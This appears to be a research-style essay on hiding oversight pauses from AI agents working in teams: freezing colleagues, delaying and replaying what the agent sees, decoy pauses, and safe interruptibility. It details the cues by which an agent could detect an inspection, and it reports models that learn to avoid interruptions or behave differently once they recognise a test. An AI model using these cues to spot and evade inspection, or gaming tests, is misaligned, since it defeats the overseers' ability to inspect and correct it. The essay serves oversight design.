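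The freeze does change what A is likely to conclude. A still notices the gap, but B, C and D are no further ahead than A, so it looks like a general outage. If there are twelve general outages for every inspection, as in the earlier illustration, and inspections always stop the whole team, A should put the chance of an inspection at one in thirteen. It would have been one in eight if A's colleagues had kept working.

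The people also notice something, because four agents have gone quiet instead of one. Anyone waiting for one of those agents may write to ask whether the system is down. If that message goes to the whole team, A will be able to read it after resuming.

A freeze is harder for A to notice if it is timed for when both people are away. At their usual rate, a 7-minute freeze has an even chance of passing without an event from either person, but a 40-minute freeze has less than a 2 per cent chance. If both are away for the night, the group is almost closed, and the missing time shows up only in the morning. Between six in the evening and nine the next day, A would normally take 450 steps, and with the 40-minute freeze it takes 430. If A can't read a clock, it could easily mistake this 4 per cent difference for a slow night.

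The agents also won't stop at exactly the same moment if the inspector waits for each to finish its current step. With 2-minute steps, B, C and D would stop about a minute after A on average and produce 0.3 extra events. The inspector can avoid this small cue by stopping them in the middle of a step.

### Slowing the whole team instead

An inspector could slow a group's clock instead of stopping it. Gupta, Yocum and colleagues call this time dilation in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2006). They divided all the times that a virtual machine receives by a fixed factor and sent it proportionally fewer timer signals. With a factor of 10, the machine's clock advances one second for every ten that pass outside, so the outside world appears to run ten times as fast.

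They wanted to test software on faster networks than anyone could buy. In one test, they slowed the clock of an old machine with a 10-megabit connection by a factor of 50. Its connections averaged 9.25 megabits a second by its own clock, close to the 9.39 they measured on modern hardware. To make the network seem ordinary from inside a slowed machine, they slowed the network too, cutting its bandwidth and lengthening its delays by the same factor. The timing of individual packets then looked nearly the same from inside as it did on a machine that hadn't been slowed.

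The method fails for anything outside what Gupta and colleagues call the dilation envelope, the part of the system that they can slow. Suppose a reply normally takes R + δ, where R is the time spent inside the envelope and δ the time spent outside it. With a factor of S, the reply seems to arrive too early by a fraction

(1 − 1/S) × δ / (R + δ).

For a network with long delays, δ is tiny and so is the error. But nearly all of the time a person takes to reply is outside the envelope. If the agents run at half speed, S is 2 and the fraction is close to one half, so a colleague who takes ten minutes to answer seems to them to take five.

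In the example team, running at half speed for 80 minutes would give the inspector the same 40 minutes as a single stop. All four agents could alternate between two minutes of work and two minutes of standing still. A would take 20 steps in that time and see 8 events from the people, instead of the 4 expected at full speed. Even at full speed, 8 or more events would occur by chance in about 5 per cent of 20-step periods, so this is far less striking than 4 events at a single step. The other three agents would still lose a total of 120 agent-minutes. A would also keep acting throughout, so the method is unsuitable if the inspector wants to stop A for fear of what it might do next.

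### Environments that control their own time

Some test environments for agents are closed groups from the start, because a program produces everything the agent sees. ARE, a platform from Meta, runs environments of this kind. Its first one imitates a mobile phone, with apps for messages, calendars, shopping and taxis. According to *ARE* (2025), simulated time passes while the agent is thinking, so the situation may change before a slow agent acts.

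This caused a problem when the model itself was unavailable, because an agent shouldn't miss a deadline when the company that runs the model has an outage or limits the number of requests. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,120 test scenarios for ARE, solved it by halting the simulated clock while waiting for a response, then resuming it with an offset that matched the time the response should have taken, so that the agent's thinking time counted towards its deadlines but the outage didn't.

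An inspector could presumably hide a pause in the same way. If someone held a model's response for 40 minutes, the contacts in the simulation would send nothing, and the agent's clock tool would show the expected time. ARE already halts the whole environment for a kind of inspection when the agent reports that it has finished a task, and a separate program checks its actions before the next request arrives. Simulated time can also run faster than real time. If the agent calls a tool to wait, the simulation skips to the next event, so hours can pass in minutes.

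Gaia2 includes scenarios that test whether agents act on time. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a taxi, and must order it itself if nobody has answered after 3 minutes. The agent must take most timed actions no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. Froger and colleagues tested models from 2025. GPT-5, set to reason at length, completed none of these scenarios, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1 per cent. When the researchers stopped counting thinking time, the scores rose to 34.4 and 26.7 per cent.

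The scores are old, and faster models may well do better. But the comparison shows that freezing an agent's surroundings can change its results even if the agent notices nothing. When thinking time doesn't count, the world in effect stops each time the agent thinks, and deadlines become much easier to meet. An inspector should therefore stop the simulated clock only during the inspection and let it run during the agent's ordinary thinking.

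*SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to freeze a group. SimWorld is a simulated city in which agents can, for instance, compete to deliver orders. In its synchronous mode, the simulation moves to the next step only after every agent has chosen an action. If an inspector holds back A's action, the whole city waits, and the inspector doesn't need synchronised clocks or stored messages. In the asynchronous mode, the simulation moves on every tenth of a second, using whatever actions it has received. A 40-minute pause would last 24,000 steps, and A's competitors would have taken the best orders.

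A real team could also work in lockstep, so that any agent could stop at any time without falling behind the others, but everyone would have to wait for the slowest agent in each round. If the agents' steps averaged 2 minutes but varied as much as the gaps between events in the Poisson model, a round with four agents would take 4.2 minutes on average, and a round with twenty would take 7.2. The team would lose half its speed or more every day to hide an occasional inspection, and people would still not wait their turn.

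### How the set to freeze grows

Real teams usually share services with other teams. If A's team keeps its code on a server that ten other teams use, stopping the server interrupts all of them, but leaving it running lets A see signs of their progress. For example, if A opens ticket number 5,012 just before the pause and gets number 5,040 just after it, A can tell that others opened 27 tickets in between, even if it never reads them. Nobody can freeze the observable set of an agent that searches the web.

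Suppose the inspector wants a 40-minute pause to add no more than 0.8 events, the number an unhidden 2-minute pause would add. The sources still running could then produce at most 1.2 events an hour. Since A normally sees 24 an hour, the inspector would have to stop the sources of 95 per cent of them. In the example team, the people alone produce 25 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that could continue.

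The amount of lost work rises with the number of agents. In a group of 50, hiding a 40-minute pause of one agent means pausing the other 49 too, which loses 49 × 40 = 1,960 agent-minutes, or nearly 33 hours of work. The inspector may also have to tell everyone who depends on those agents why they have stopped, and some of those people will mention the pause.

Each agent that the inspector freezes is also another agent that might notice the pause. When B, C and D resume, they see the same unexplained events from the people as A does, and any of them might remark on them in the team's chat. If each agent independently had a 5 per cent chance of noticing, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of four would notice, and a 92 per cent chance with 50 agents. The true figures are probably lower, because agents that run on the same model and see the same events will tend to notice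 or miss them together. Even so, freezing more colleagues doesn't always make a pause safer, and a large freeze that the agents discover may be worse than a small one.

### What simulated colleagues gain and lose

If simulated colleagues replace the human ones, an inspector can pause the whole group, because the inspector controls everything simulated colleagues do, including when they stop. In Gaia2, the user's friends and colleagues follow schedules that human annotators wrote in advance, and a language model wrote their earlier messages from short descriptions of each person. If the simulation stops, these simulated people stop too, and they don't ask afterward where the agent has been.

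A capable agent may notice that it is dealing with a simulation. Froger and colleagues list inconsistencies they have not yet removed. For example, a contact may send messages while the calendar shows them as busy, or mention a photo that isn't among the user's files. An agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently, which would defeat the purpose of hiding the pause.

If A works for real people, an inspection in a simulated office also has the drawback of showing only how A treats scripted ones. Moving A there in the middle of a job would be easy for A to notice, because it would lose contact with colleagues it had spoken to minutes earlier. Simulated colleagues are therefore better suited to tests before an agent starts work than to inspections afterward.

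In some Gaia2 scenarios, other agents operate the apps, and the main agent has to ask them for what it needs. These helpers work only on request and then report back. If someone pauses the main agent while no request is open, the helpers have nothing to do and can't get ahead of it. A real team could use the same arrangement to avoid having to freeze this part of what the agent can observe, but it would lose the work that independent colleagues would have done during the pause.

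## Delaying what the agent sees while others keep working

Freezing the whole team takes working time away from A's colleagues, and nobody can freeze the humans among them. An inspector could instead let everyone else keep working and delay what A sees. If A resumes after 40 minutes, it sees the messages, documents and task queue as they stood when it stopped. The inspector then feeds it the missed events slightly faster than they originally happened, until A has caught up.

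Delaying what A sees requires a filter between A and everything it reads. Until A catches up, it works from old information, while its messages and edits still go to colleagues who are up to date. That mismatch causes most of the method's problems.

### What the filter does to each channel

Messages are the easiest channel to delay. The filter holds the 8 messages sent during the pause, then releases them in their original order with shorter gaps. If the replay runs at 1.25 times normal speed, two messages sent 10 minutes apart reach A 8 minutes apart.

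To delay A's view of documents and code, the filter needs access to old versions. If the team's tools keep a version history, the filter can open the version that A's view has reached and move forward one edit at a time. For code, A can have its own working copy, which the filter updates commit by commit.

Other services vary in how easily they can provide an old view. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe a layer of software that all of an agent's tool calls pass through. It puts the agents in a fixed order and hides from each one the changes made by agents later in that order. They built it to stop agents from interfering with each other, but an inspector could use the same three techniques to delay A's view:

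- For files and simple records, the software keeps a copy after every change and lets the agent read an old one.
- Some things can't be copied, such as the list of programs running on a server. The software records the list after every change and returns an old recording.
- A free-form database query has to run on the live database, so the software first undoes the later changes.

An inspector could hardly use the last technique, because it would undo the colleagues' work whenever A asked a question. The filter would have to block those questions or let A see current data.

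The task queue is easy to delay, but the delayed view is misleading. In the running example, A's colleagues finish all 6 tasks within the first 30 minutes of the pause. When A resumes, it sees 6 open tasks, and at 1.25 times normal speed its view of the queue takes 24 minutes to empty. Any task A claims in that time is already done.

The filter must also shift every date and clock reading by the current lag, as Emulab's filter did for its file server. Here the lag shrinks throughout the catch-up, so the shift must shrink with it.

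### How fast the agent can catch up

In each minute of outside time, the filter shows A r minutes of the team's history, where r is the replay speed, so the lag shrinks by r − 1 minutes. A lag of L minutes therefore clears after

L / (r − 1) minutes.

At 1.25 times normal speed, a 40-minute lag takes 40 / 0.25 = 160 minutes to clear. In that time A sees 80 events instead of the usual 64. With Poisson arrivals, a count that averages 64 has a standard deviation of 8, so 80 is two standard deviations above average.

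The number of extra events is always λL, the size of the backlog, where λ is the event rate. The replay speed only decides how long the filter has to spread them out. A would normally see λL / (r − 1) events during the catch-up, and the standard deviation is the square root of that number. This gives

excess in standard deviations = λL / √(λL / (r − 1)) = √(λL(r − 1)).

Slower replay therefore hides the pause better but keeps A out of date for longer, as the next table shows. The "best guess" column gives how often A would correctly guess whether it had been paused, if a coin toss had decided the matter and A judged by the event count alone. The last column assumes that A saves an edit every 20 minutes to a file that also receives all of its colleagues' edits, which come at 6 an hour.

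| Replay speed | Time to catch up | Events seen (usual number) | Excess in standard deviations | Best guess correct | A's edits to a file that has changed since the version it saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 min | 32 (16) | 4.0 | 95% | 1.5 of 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 h 20 min | 48 (32) | 2.8 | 90% | 3 of 4 |
| 1.25 | 2 h 40 min | 80 (64) | 2.0 | 83% | 6 of 8 |
| 1.1 | 6 h 40 min | 176 (160) | 1.3 | 73% | 15 of 20 |
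| 1.05 | 13 h 20 min | 336 (320) | 0.9 | 67% | 30 of 40 |

All of these are much harder to notice than 16 events at a single step. But even after more than 13 hours of replay, the count is slightly stronger evidence than an unhidden 2-minute pause, for which the best guess is right 64 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that events arrive independently at a steady rate, that A knows this rate, that A's own steps keep their usual pace, and that A counts over exactly the catch-up period. A real agent doesn't know when the catch-up began, so it would do worse than the table suggests. Bursts of work also help the inspector by making the catch-up harder to detect. If events come in groups of four, the excess at 1.25 times normal speed falls from two standard deviations to one.

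Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, prove a more general version of this result for network traffic. In their model, a sender slips extra packets into someone else's stream, and a watcher who knows the normal rate λ tries to detect them. With Poisson arrivals, the total packet count contains all the evidence. Over a time T, the sender can hide a number of extra packets proportional to √(λT). If the number grows faster than this, the watcher will almost certainly detect them. They find the same square-root limit when the gaps between packets are independent but follow some other distribution.

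A pause always leaves λL extra events, so this limit determines how long the catch-up must take. Keeping the excess to one standard deviation requires a catch-up of λL² minutes, which is 40 minutes for a 10-minute pause, 640 minutes for a 40-minute pause and 16 days for a four-hour pause. Doubling the pause quadruples the catch-up time, so the method suits short pauses much better than long ones.

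One way around the limit works if the whole team stops overnight. The inspector can replay events at normal speed for the rest of the day, so that A reaches the end of the team's working day 40 minutes after everyone else and has nothing left to catch up on.

The inspector could also speed up A. If A took a step every 96 seconds during the catch-up, it would take 100 steps in 160 minutes and see 80 events, which is its usual 0.8 per step. A could not tell from this ratio that its steps and the events were both coming faster. This works only if the model and its tools can run 25 per cent faster than normal.

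### Delivery on a fixed schedule

A team could also deliver news to A at fixed times, whether or not anyone has paused A. Computer security researchers use a similar method against timing channels, in which the time a system takes to respond reveals something secret. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator, a program placed between the system and the outside that delays the system's outputs so that their timing can reveal only a limited amount of information. The designer can set the limit as low as necessary, but this slows the system.

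*Poster*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, describes a later version for web services that predicts how long each type of request should take and releases the answer at the predicted time. As long as every answer is ready by then, an observer learns only the number of answers. If an answer is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, and the switch reveals some information. With reasonable settings, responses took about 30 per cent longer, and the timing of 100,000 requests could reveal at most 850 bits. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, so increasing the number to a million would raise the limit by only about a fifth.

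Such a limit would keep most of a long confidential document secret, but it would do little to hide a pause, because one bit is enough to reveal whether someone paused A. The inspector therefore needs a schedule that never slips, and also needs to check what A can learn from things the schedule doesn't control.

Suppose A receives an hourly digest of everything its colleagues have done, with 24 events on average. If someone pauses A for 40 minutes between two digests, the second still arrives on time with the usual number of events, so A can't infer the pause from a backlog. But it can still infer the pause from its own step count. A normally takes 30 steps between digests, and this time it has taken 10. If its hourly step count varied as much as the event counts do, A would take 10 or fewer steps in only about two hours out of 100,000.

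The inspector can weaken this cue by pausing A from 20 minutes before a digest is due until 20 minutes after. A then takes 20 steps in each of two consecutive hours. Counts of 20 or fewer would occur in about 3.5 per cent of ordinary hours, so two in a row would be unusual but not astonishing. If an agent's tool calls take anything from a few seconds to half an hour, its step count probably varies too much for it to detect the pause this way.

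If a digest arrives after every 30 steps, regardless of the time, the original cue returns. The digest after a pause would cover 100 minutes and contain about 40 events instead of 24, and only about one ordinary digest in 580 would contain that many. Holding some of those events for later digests would avoid the jump, but A would then be behind its colleagues, and the replay calculation would apply again.

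### Changes based on an old version

Delayed reading does little harm if A only reads. When A writes, its changes go into documents and code that have moved on.

The table above shows roughly how often this happens. Over the whole catch-up, about 75 per cent of A's edits go to a file that has changed since the version A saw, compared with 18 per cent normally. This proportion is the same at every replay speed, so a slower catch-up produces more conflicts only because it lasts longer. If the team spread its edits evenly over ten files, the proportion would be about 18 per cent during the catch-up and 2 per cent normally.

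If the system refuses such an edit, A has a cue. If it accepts the edit and overwrites the newer version, a colleague loses work and will probably ask A about it. The inspector could try to merge the two versions. *Managing Update Conflicts in Bayou, a Weakly Connected Replicated Storage System*, by Terry, Theimer and colleagues, describes how to do this in Bayou, a Xerox PARC storage system for computers that are often disconnected. Each change includes a check that detects conflicts and a procedure for merging the change if there is one.

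Merging two agents' text is easier than reconciling what the agents intended. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an agent that reads a code file and writes a program using one of its functions, f_A, while another agent renames that function to func_A. Each has done its job correctly, but the program no longer runs. The changes are in different files, so a line-by-line merge would find no conflict. Lyu and colleagues doubt that a language model could reliably review such merges, because it would have to work out from the code alone why each agent had made its changes.

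Some errors cause no visible failure. In a test on a live computer cluster, Lyu and colleagues had one agent repair services running a faulty software version. Another agent prepared a trial release by copying one of those services, but it had read the version before the repair, so it copied the faulty one. Both agents reported success. The copy would have caused trouble only when the next release sent users to it.

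Errors like these happen in ordinary teams too, since a model may reason for minutes between reading a file and changing it. Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents passed only 13 per cent of trials across ten workloads where agents needed the same data. So one more such error may not make A suspect a pause. But the low pass rate also suggests that a 40-minute lag could do a lot of damage, even if A never notices it.

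Their own remedy is to tell an agent when something it has read changes, and let it correct only the affected work. With a fairly cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, the agent misjudged whether a change mattered in 5 per cent of trials. An inspector who wants to hide the pause has to withhold these notices.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail outside the team or making a payment, are even riskier. The filter could hold them until A has caught up, but if A catches up at 1.25 times normal speed, it might wait more than two and a half hours for a confirmation that usually takes seconds.

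### Which expectations about shared data break

Databases that keep copies on several servers have a related problem, because a user may read from a server that hasn't received the latest changes. These databases can offer four session guarantees, which keep the data each user sees consistent with what that user has already read and written. The guarantees are a useful checklist for the filter.

| Guarantee | What A can expect | How a delayed view can break it |
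|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Its own earlier changes appear whenever it reads | A edits the current document, then sees an old version without the edit |
| Monotonic reads | Nothing it has already seen disappears | A search tool bypasses the filter and shows a new paragraph, which is missing when A opens the document |
| Writes follow reads | A change appears only after the changes its author had read | A reads a colleague's comment on a table before the table appears |
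| Monotonic writes | Its own changes take effect in order | The filter holds back one conflicting edit and lets a later one through |

None of the four requires recent data. If A only reads, and the filter starts every channel from the same moment and advances them together, A can be 40 minutes behind without breaking any of them. This is why all channels should replay at the same speed, even if some could catch up faster.

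Once A writes, "read your writes" is the hardest guarantee to keep, because the filter has to add A's edits to the old version it shows. Suppose A improves a paragraph that B deleted half an hour ago. The filter can show A the improved paragraph for a while, then show B deleting it, as if B had disliked the new wording. A might ask B why, and B wouldn't understand the question.

Some file systems are designed to make this kind of delay hard to hide. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, designed one for users who don't trust the server that stores their files. If the server delays showing a user even one change, that user and the user who made it will never see each other's changes again, which they can easily discover by talking to each other. A filter on such a server could therefore delay A's view but never let it catch up. An inspector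 who controls A's own software could avoid this by placing the filter after that software's file checks.

### Conversations across the lag

Without a filter, a 40-minute pause makes A read 8 messages late. With replay at 1.25 times normal speed, A reads 40 messages late, by an average of 20 minutes, because new ones keep arriving while it catches up. Some will be questions that someone else has already answered. If A replies to them, it will seem to its colleagues to be unaware of the last half hour's discussion, and one of them may say so.

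Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with plans, in which one agent sends out a plan, a second corrects it, and a third starts work before reading the correction. A delayed view can similarly leave A working from outdated information for the rest of the morning.

Delays are harder to hide in direct exchanges. Suppose A asks C a question just after resuming, and C answers within a minute. If the filter keeps all events in order, the answer has to wait behind 40 minutes of older events. A receives it after about 33 minutes, or 16 steps, although C usually answers by the next step. If the filter lets the answer jump ahead, it may mention a decision or a file that A hasn't seen yet. A person chatting with A would notice the lag within one or two messages, whether the filter kept their messages in order or let them jump ahead.

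As with a frozen team, the filter can correct timestamps but not the times that colleagues mention in their messages. Questions about A's absence also arrive late. If a colleague asked "are you still there?" 25 minutes into the pause, A receives the question 20 minutes after resuming, after ten steps of steady work. The filter could drop the question, but the colleague may bring it up again. Rewriting it would give A false information, which raises its own ethical problems.

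The filter has no good way to handle reassigned work. If A's claim on a task expired and B took over, showing the task as still A's means that A will repeat B's work. That is harmless for some tasks, such as setting a value that B has already set, but if B has already opened a ticket for a customer, A will open a second one. If the filter shows the reassignment at once, A learns that a colleague stopped relying on A.

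### Which roles suit a delayed view

The method can work for an agent that mostly reads and seldom needs a quick answer, such as one that writes a daily summary of the team's decisions or reviews finished reports. Edwards, Mynatt and colleagues (1997) observe that people who collaborate at different times rarely need to coordinate closely or know of each other's changes immediately. Such an agent also tends to see fewer events. If A saw only 2 events an hour, the inspector could replay events at double speed after a 40-minute pause, and A would catch up in 40 minutes. The best guess from the event count would then be right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent in the example team.

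A programming agent may be a candidate if it works on its own copy of the code and merges its changes later. Separate copies may even help such agents. Yang and colleagues cite a system called CAID, which scored 63.3 per cent when each agent had its own copy and 55.5 per cent when they shared one. The inspector should pause A early enough for the replay to finish before the merge, because A will have to deal with the current code at that point anyway.

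A delayed view is unsuitable for an agent that edits a document with others, takes tasks from a shared queue or talks to people in real time. In those roles, A's colleagues would notice the lag even if A didn't, and the filter would not stop them from mentioning it to each other and eventually to A. A delayed view is also a poor choice for an agent that responds to emergencies, because the situation might have changed by the time the agent sees it.

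## Routine pauses and open disclosure instead of concealment

If an inspector can't freeze A's surroundings or delay what A sees, A may well notice the gap. The inspector can still make the gap's cause hard to guess if similar gaps often happen for other reasons. Or the inspector can tell A about the pause.

### Ordinary causes of gaps

An agent may have to wait because of an outage, a usage limit, a slow test or a late approval, or because machines are scarce and a scheduler runs other agents first.

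Nobody seems to have published how often each of these delays an agent in a working team, and it probably varies a lot between teams. An inspector should therefore count long gaps in the team's own logs. Agent A takes 1,000 steps in about 33 hours of work. If the logs show 20 long gaps in that time, the true rate is probably between 12 and 31 per 1,000 steps.

### The chance that a gap was an inspection

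By Bayes' rule, if inspections cause i gaps per 1,000 steps and ordinary causes produce o gaps that look the same to A, then

P(inspection | gap) = i / (i + o).

With 1 inspection and 20 ordinary gaps, the chance that a given gap is an inspection is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If ordinary gaps are as rare as inspections, the chance is 50 per cent.

This holds only if inspections and ordinary gaps look the same to A. If A's colleagues kept working during a gap, A can rule out a general outage, which might account for twelve of the twenty ordinary gaps. Many ordinary gaps also come with an explanation, such as an error message about a usage limit. If only two of the twenty come without one, an unexplained gap is much more likely to be an inspection than gaps in general are. A gap's length can also help A identify an inspection. If every inspection takes about 40 minutes and only one ordinary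 gap in twenty does, a 40-minute gap is as likely to be an inspection as not.

| What A knows about the gap | Inspections | Ordinary gaps that look the same | Chance of an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it was long | 1 per 1,000 steps | 20 per 1,000 steps | 5% |
| Its colleagues kept working | 1 per 1,000 steps | 8 per 1,000 steps | 11% |
| It came without an explanation | 1 per 1,000 steps | 2 per 1,000 steps | 33% |
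| It lasted about 40 minutes | 1 per 1,000 steps | 1 per 1,000 steps | 50% |
| It followed a certain kind of action | After 30% of these actions | After 2% of these actions | 94% |

The last row shows the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the inspector stops A after 30 per cent of its requests for access to restricted files, while ordinary gaps follow 2 per cent of them. A gap after such a request is then an inspection with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent, however common ordinary gaps are elsewhere. A could discover this pattern without knowing the inspector's policy. If gaps followed three of its first ten requests, ordinary gaps alone would produce that result less than once in a thousand times.

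Adding harmless pauses after the same kind of request has a limited benefit, because even if a pause followed every request, 30 per cent of those pauses would still be inspections. The timing and length of a pause must therefore not depend on what the agent did.

### Routine pauses and their cost

One way to achieve this is to draw the times and lengths of pauses at random in advance and use only some of them for inspections. An inspector following up a suspicious action waits for the next scheduled pause. A may still expect an inspection because it knows what it did, but the pause gives it no further evidence. If the inspection takes longer than the scheduled pause, the inspector can finish it on a copy of A.

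The delay can be dangerous because A keeps acting in the meantime. If pauses come at random, once every 50 steps on average, the inspector waits an average of 100 minutes. In an emergency, the inspector should stop A immediately and accept that A may guess why.

Routine pauses also use up working time. To reduce the chance that a gap is an inspection to p, there must be (1 − p)/p other gaps for each inspection. The next table assumes one inspection and one similar ordinary gap per 1,000 steps, and gives the extra time as a share of the 2,000 minutes those steps normally take.

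| Chance that a gap is an inspection | Routine pauses to add | Extra time, 40-minute pauses | Extra time, 5-minute pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None | None |
| 20% | 3 | 2 h (6%) | 15 min (0.75%) |
| 10% | 8 | 5 h 20 min (16%) | 40 min (2%) |
| 5% | 18 | 12 h (36%) | 1 h 30 min (4.5%) |
| 1% | 98 | 65 h 20 min (196%) | 8 h 10 min (24.5%) |

Short pauses clearly achieve more for the disruption they cause. Inspecting A while it is already waiting for something else is even less disruptive. If a person takes half an hour to approve a request, the inspector can read A's records in that time without adding a gap, as long as the inspection doesn't delay the approval.

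What happens after a pause can still reveal its purpose. If A receives corrections only after inspections, it can infer from each correction that the pause was an inspection, so the inspector should send corrections at other times. Colleagues also shouldn't know which pauses are inspections, because they may tell A.

### Interrupting an agent that learns

An agent that learns from experience may come to avoid whatever leads to a pause. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the goal of research on this problem as an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions when someone interrupts it.

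*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The paper describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns cut its expected reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, less than it earns for sorting, so it may learn to stay inside even though its owners want the boxes brought in.

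A second example shows how an agent can learn to prevent interruptions. The agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move to another place and earn 1 per step. In the other place, someone may interrupt it, which removes that step's reward and sends it back. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent loses at least half of its steps in the other place to interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task therefore stays where it is and is never interrupted.

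Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, during which it follows an imposed rule, such as "stop moving", instead of its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if any bias from interruptions disappears over time, so that it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The agent must also keep exploring, so at first it obeys only some interruptions, and the probability that it obeys rises towards 1.

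Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. After a step with reward r, they move the estimate for the last action towards

- Q-learning: r + γ × (estimate for the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (estimate for the next action actually taken)

where γ is the weight given to later rewards. An interruption can change the next action taken but not which action is best, so Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

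### Interruptions in a group

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of two self-driving cars to show that safe algorithms for single agents aren't enough for a team. Adam's car drives in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for passing. Both cars are rewarded for speed and penalized for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty reduces its reward less than Adam's braking would. Adam can still control his own car, but he is afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road and he needs to.

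In a group, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, and the agents may never settle on a stable set of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore don't require each agent to end up with an optimal policy. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, even as the probability θ that they obey an interruption rises to 1. And each update must be independent of θ once the current estimates, the situation and the action are known:

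P(next estimate | current estimates, situation, action, θ) = P(next estimate | current estimates, situation, action).

Agents that see everyone's actions can meet both conditions. They learn a value for each combination of actions, such as "I accelerate and Adam brakes". Interruptions change how often each combination occurs, but not the reward or situation that follows. For a given combination, θ therefore doesn't affect what the agents learn, as long as their learning rule doesn't use θ. Q-learning, for example, doesn't use it.

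Independent learners see only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to show why this causes trouble. Agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force a to play 0 and b to play 1. Suppose b currently prefers 1 and makes a random choice in a share ε of its uninterrupted steps. When a plays 0, the chance that b matches it is

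(1 − θ) × ε / 2.

If ε is 0.2, that chance is 10 per cent without interruptions and 5 per cent when θ is one half. Agent a can't see that someone forced b's choice. It only observes that playing 0 brings a reward less often, so it learns from b's interruptions as if they were part of the game.

The fix is to tell every agent at the end of each step whether any of them was interrupted, and to have them all leave interrupted steps out of their learning. The agents need this information because they can't disregard an interruption they don't know about. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this method restores dynamic safe interruptibility for independent learners.

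Leaving out interrupted steps works in the paper's model because interruptions depend on the situation and the actions chosen, not on the result. If overseers instead interrupted an agent only after a search returned a confidential file, the agent's remaining records would suggest that searches never return confidential files. Leaving out steps also discards a lot of experience in large groups. If overseers interrupt each agent independently in 5 per cent of steps, 81 per cent of steps remain usable with four agents, but only 8 per cent with fifty.

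### Why the proofs don't settle the matter for language models

The proofs for groups apply to agents that keep their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions put it in. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safe, and developers usually train language models with such methods.

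The interruptions in both papers also differ from a pause, because an interrupted agent keeps taking steps under an imposed rule, while a paused agent takes none and its colleagues continue without it. The results concern learning, so a safely interruptible agent may know that someone interrupted it, as long as this doesn't change what it learns about its task.

An agent's weights normally stay the same while it works, so a pause won't train A to avoid later pauses. But A can write about the pause in its notes, and a developer may later use the team's logs for training. If that training rewards speed by wall-clock time, every action that tends to lead to a pause will be scored as slow. The developer should subtract the paused time before calculating the reward, which requires an accurate record of pauses.

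### How recognising a test changes behaviour

The main argument for concealment is that an agent may behave differently if it knows someone is examining it. Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that models from Chinese companies went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

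A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it recognised a test.

How models act on this recognition is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers just one environment. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar result. Suppressing the model's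 internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour (Zvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Other models have behaved worse in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their behaviour seemed to depend most on what they thought the test was measuring. They respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they identified this correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they took it to be a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, and the wrong guesses may have come from harder cases.

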